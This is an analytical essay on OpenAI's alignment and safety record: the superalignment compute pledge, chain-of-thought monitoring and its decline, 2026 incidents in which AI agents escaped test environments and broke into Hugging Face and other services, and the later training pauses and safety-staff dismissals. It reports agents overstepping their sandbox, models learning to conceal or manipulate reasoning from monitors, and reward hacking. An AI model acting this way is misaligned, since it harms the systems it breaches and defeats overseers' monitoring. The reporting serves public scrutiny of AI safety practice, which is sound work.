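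The researchers who left are also a skewed sample, since those who got the compute they wanted had less reason to leave or talk to a reporter. Chen told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. Their refusals are some evidence of confidence in the research programme, but the account comes from Chen, and his direct reports are the people least likely to have trouble getting chips.

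Chen told Latent Space that probably few new bets remain before models can come up with more of the innovations themselves. If he is right, OpenAI loses little by concentrating its compute on a few large projects. But if the automated researcher takes much longer than planned, the company will still need people to find new methods, and it will have made that work harder for some who wanted to do it.

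## Alignment as part of the core business: the claim and the safety record

Heaven also asked Chen and Pachocki about the researchers who had left over safety. The best known was Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 and wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Chen replied that departures are "highly personal decisions", and that a researcher may believe in an approach and then find the field moving away from it. Both men said that alignment was now part of the core business rather than one team's concern. Pachocki argued that models don't work at all unless they behave as people expect. He added that two years earlier the risks OpenAI imagined were mostly theoretical, but many alignment problems had since become practical.

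Chen's reply may be true of some people who left, but it doesn't answer Leike, whose complaint was about priorities. It is also nearly all that Chen said about alignment in his own words. He didn't name a method, a budget, a test or anyone in charge of alignment. Sutskever, by contrast, told Heaven in October 2023 that his new priority was to work out how to stop a superintelligence (an AI far smarter than people) from going rogue, rather than to build the next GPT or DALL·E.

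### The superalignment team and its 20%

OpenAI announced the superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in a July 2023 post called *Introducing Superalignment*. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI smarter than people. The usual method, in which people rate a model's answers, fails when the raters can no longer tell good work from bad. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a person, and have many copies of it do much of the remaining research.

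OpenAI promised the team less than the fifth of its resources that Heaven describes. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, which covered only compute, and only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would have been due 20, or about 5 a year, however much OpenAI bought later. Once the company was using 500 units a year, the team's share would have been 1%.

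The team seems not to have received even that. In May 2024, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter.

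Leike resigned within hours of the announcement that Sutskever was leaving, and OpenAI broke up the team that week, less than a year after founding it. The remaining members moved to other research groups. A year later, Chen and Pachocki said that alignment no longer belonged to one team. OpenAI had adopted that arrangement after losing both of the team's leaders.

### Does alignment need a team of its own?

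There is a good argument for spreading alignment work across teams. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what its training rewards, so the people who design the rewards are doing alignment even if nobody calls it that. A separate team that takes no part in training can only advise, or test the finished model. Pachocki makes a related point in his 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, where he writes that concrete progress on alignment has usually come out of general AI research, and gives training on human feedback as one example.

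*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, which covers Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, reports that about 200 people at OpenAI now work on safety, in several teams. One team writes the company's specification of how models should behave, and others do some of the research that the superalignment team used to do.

The argument for a separate team is mostly that it protects alignment work from product pressure. When the same people are responsible for a model's safety and for finishing it on time, the deadline is easier to see than the safety problems. Product-minded organisations also tend to put off alignment problems that don't yet hurt a product. Outsiders can ask whether a team received its stated budget, as Kahn did, whereas they would find it very hard to tell whether work spread across many teams is keeping up with the rest of the company.

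Pachocki's reason for reserving compute for the most scalable methods is that other projects would otherwise crowd them out. That is also a reason to reserve compute for alignment. OpenAI could do this and still keep alignment researchers in every group, as long as somebody had the authority to stop a run.

Such an arrangement would depend on experienced people, and OpenAI has lost many of them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that recent departures as of August 2026 included Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. People leave for many reasons, so these departures don't prove there was a dispute.

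### Monitoring the chain of thought

The best example of the practical work Chen and Pachocki meant is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a paper from the same month as the profile. Chen and Pachocki are among its roughly forty authors, who came from several competing companies, universities and safety organisations. The paper proposes using a second model to read a reasoning model's chain of thought and flag signs of planned misbehaviour. This can work because a model has to use the written steps as working memory when a problem is hard enough, so a complicated bad plan is likely to appear in them.

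Korbak, Balesni and colleagues also called the opportunity fragile. If training penalises bad thoughts, a model may learn to hide them and still misbehave. More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning text drift away from readable language, and new designs might let models reason without writing. They asked developers to measure how well monitoring works on each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

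OpenAI had acted on part of this before the paper existed. According to Pachocki, it hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. It also wanted to stop competitors from copying the model. The company has since tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning.

Monitoring has nonetheless become less reliable. In the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but added that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Pachocki gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people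 and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything down.

Astra's design also caused alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which part of the reasoning never appears in natural language. This is close to what the 2025 paper warned about. Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited how far it used the technique. OpenAI followed the paper's advice to measure and publish, then released the model anyway, with extra monitoring of all external use in which Astra can operate tools.

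### The 2026 incidents and the warnings before them

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed the agents to do this and did not notice for several days.

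OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Sabin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that staff saw in late May that models were getting out of their test environment and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI admitted these failures itself, so they are hard to dismiss as critics' complaints.

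The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Newsroom America, the recipients included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no new safeguards.

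According to a Chinese summary of the investigation (杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*), Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and Altman was not deeply involved. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but recognises that it must improve faster. He did not deny that the emails existed. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that OpenAI should replace its management (Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). That goes well beyond what two emails can support, but the executives' answer is the clearest known case of OpenAI putting a release schedule ahead of a safety concern. Leike had complained about such priorities two years earlier.

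### The training pauses

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August 2026, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, because it had focused on the runs it considered riskiest.

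The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

OpenAI used the pause to test the new safeguards. It says these tests made up most of the experiments it ran on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August, measured by chips used. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and argued that companies need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

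The restrictions that OpenAI imposed in July caused a sharp fall in the computing power it used for reinforcement learning. A later restriction on Astra alone had much less effect on the total. On 7 August preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks, and OpenAI restricted it to more secure environments. In the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If *A* is the earlier Astra allocation and *B* the allocation to everything else, then

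0.172*B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9*A*.

Astra therefore had about a quarter of the chips in this comparison, and the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting the most dangerous model still has value, since work on weaker ones is presumably less risky. But as OpenAI points out, most of the compute will probably go elsewhere, so pausing one model is unlikely to slow AI research in general by much.

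### Chen's second London interview

Chen said much more about safety when he spoke to MIT Technology Review again at the end of September, in an interview headlined "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot". According to Newsroom America's summary, he called the hacks accidents. He said the known cases belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped.

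The explanation was already incomplete, because on the day of the interview OpenAI reported another incident, from 20 September, in which agents again reached computers they weren't supposed to access, weeks after the new safeguards. The company had just paused training of its latest models for a second time. It was still reviewing records of agent activity back to January, so nobody yet knew how many cases lay outside the cluster. OpenAI said it had flagged the September activity within 15 minutes, down from several days. It was slower to tell others, and the Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to report a breach of the national health-care system.

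Chen said that OpenAI now treats training itself as insecure and monitors all training runs, not just released models. Specialised models read the chains of thought, and people review what those models flag. He also said that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety, especially monitoring. If that share applies to the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, it comes to $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year. This commitment is far more concrete than anything in the 2025 profile, but it doesn't revive the superalignment pledge, because monitoring catches bad behaviour in today's models, whereas the superalignment team was supposed to find out how to make much smarter ones trustworthy. The timing also suggests that OpenAI had been spending too little on monitoring while Chen and Pachocki were calling alignment part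 of the core business.

Newsroom America quotes Chen as telling the magazine that he does "kind of reject the premise" that visible incidents mean OpenAI isn't training safe and aligned models. Logically, he has a point, because a company that watches its agents more closely and publishes more will have more incidents on record. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their systems escaped from tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both traced the incidents partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to earn its reward in unintended ways. Anthropic had these incidents even though Leike joined it in 2024 to continue his work on superalignment, so having such a team evidently doesn't prevent them. Much of what failed at OpenAI was ordinary security and supervision, which the superalignment team had never been responsible for.

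Incident reports are stronger evidence about particular decisions. OpenAI's own account shows that some runs were not monitored and that people who saw a problem in May did not stop the test. If responsibility for alignment is spread across a company, someone close to each test needs the information and authority to stop it. That evidently didn't happen in May, and a visible lapse like this counts against the 2025 claim much more than the total number of incidents.

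Chen also refused to let OpenAI fall far behind the frontier, calling that a horrible strategy. He wants the company to set a norm for the industry instead. He expects freely downloadable models to match the agents behind the Hugging Face incident within six months to a year, and thinks some people will deliberately train them to attack infrastructure.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki had published *An Alien Mind* three weeks earlier, and his tone in it is closer to Sutskever's than to the 2025 profile's. He calls alignment the core problem of AI research and divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, which includes following instructions and working out what people want. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or the situation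 is unfamiliar. Pachocki says he generally means value alignment when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment.

This exposes a weakness in what he told Heaven in 2025. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so the business has a strong reason to improve goal alignment. Customers are much less likely to notice how a model would behave in untested situations or when there are no signs that it is being monitored. Commercial pressure therefore does less to improve value alignment, even though Pachocki considers value alignment the more important of the two.

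He also acknowledges weaknesses in the methods. One is to reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. Another method is to build on the good behaviour a model learns from its pretraining text, but further training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its principles to permit whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki writes that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that progress on alignment may not keep ahead of progress in intelligence.

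He concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, which governments or outside auditors could enforce. Pachocki was also among more than 1,000 employees of AI companies who signed the July letter "Pacing The Frontier", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

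Chen and Pachocki disagree less than their tones suggest. Pachocki also wants OpenAI to stay at the frontier, and says it directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay there. He hopes to use the automated researcher on alignment, much as the superalignment team once planned. Mowshowitz objects that an automated alignment researcher and a self-improving AI seem nearly the same invention, so working towards one also brings the other closer. Pachocki would probably accept that, since he argues that safety and capability research are intertwined. This overlap makes his plan depend on how OpenAI uses the system once it exists, and on whether anyone can tell if its alignment research is sound.

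### The October dismissals

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written the monitorability paper with Chen and Pachocki, and Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

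OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specifics or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra's monitorability to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

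Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the evidence OpenAI is withholding. A company may have good reasons not to publish personnel matters, and employees can break rules while doing valuable work. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The letter describes colleagues as "afraid to speak", and a company that makes safety everyone's job relies on ordinary employees to report problems. After the ignored emails, OpenAI had particular reason to reassure them.

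The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or give outside auditors much less access. According to Forlini, they urged the company to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors. Such auditors would matter even more if employees became reluctant to raise problems, but OpenAI still decides how much the auditors can see.
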